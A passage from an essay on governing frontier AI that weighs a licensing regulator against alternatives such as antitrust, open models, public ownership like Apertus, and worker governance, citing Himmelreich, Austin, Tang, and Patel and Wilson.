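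Himmelreich recommends making the administration itself more democratic instead of asking more people to join in more decisions, and doesn't conclude that experts should rule. A regulator that must apply a published limit, explain any departure from it and face a yearly review would partly meet that recommendation. Most of Himmelreich's objections apply more strongly to mass consultation than to a few panels with narrow tasks.

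### Would it be better to spread the power out?

Other critics would rather not build a powerful regulator, even one with an assembly. They worry that whoever controls the government could use the regulator's power to stop any frontier model for their own ends. Austin (2026) reports in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that Andrew Ferguson's Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies when Trump appointed him to the Super Intelligence Force, which manages the government's relations with those companies. Trump had also threatened to use criminal and regulatory power against companies that tried to slow down. Austin argues that the administration can approve the cooperation it likes and keep enforcement in reserve for the rest.

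Limits set in advance would reduce that danger. If the law guaranteed a licence to any model that met the panel's limit, a company that had angered the president could challenge a refusal in court. The president could still appoint engineers who produce convenient estimates, so the protection depends on independent experts and honest courts.

Antitrust enforcement would spread power without giving anyone the right to license models. It could stop cloud companies from buying into the developers they supply, and it would give customers more choice. It would also make a voluntary slowdown harder, because more companies could break the agreement. In the stag-hunt example, a company facing five rivals must be about 94.4% sure that each will cooperate, and one facing ten must be about 97.2% sure.

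Open models have a similar advantage and a similar drawback. In a July 2026 talk (SayIt, 2026), Tang described two declarations circulating in the industry. Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had supported one that described openness as an important path to safety, while Amodei and others had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a call for American support for an international effort. Both aims can be met for models well below the frontier, but they conflict at the frontier because nobody can pause a model that thousands of people have already copied.

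Public ownership could mean a state share in a private company or a publicly funded model, such as Apertus, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released in September 2025. Apertus is an open model whose training data and methods outsiders can inspect. Patel and Wilson list such public-interest AI, which Tang champions, among five ways for citizens to shape the technology. Such models give schools and hospitals an alternative to OpenAI, but Apertus is far from the frontier. Catching up would cost billions a year, and a government that did so would own the kind of system it was supposed to regulate.

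Patel and Wilson also cite the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras, who wants workers to have a large share in governing companies. They note that the idea still needs companies willing to try it. OpenAI's workers have shown that they can reverse a board's decision, but many of them owned shares whose value depended on the company's growth. People outside the company, such as a nurse in another country, would bear some of the same risks but gained no say in its decisions.
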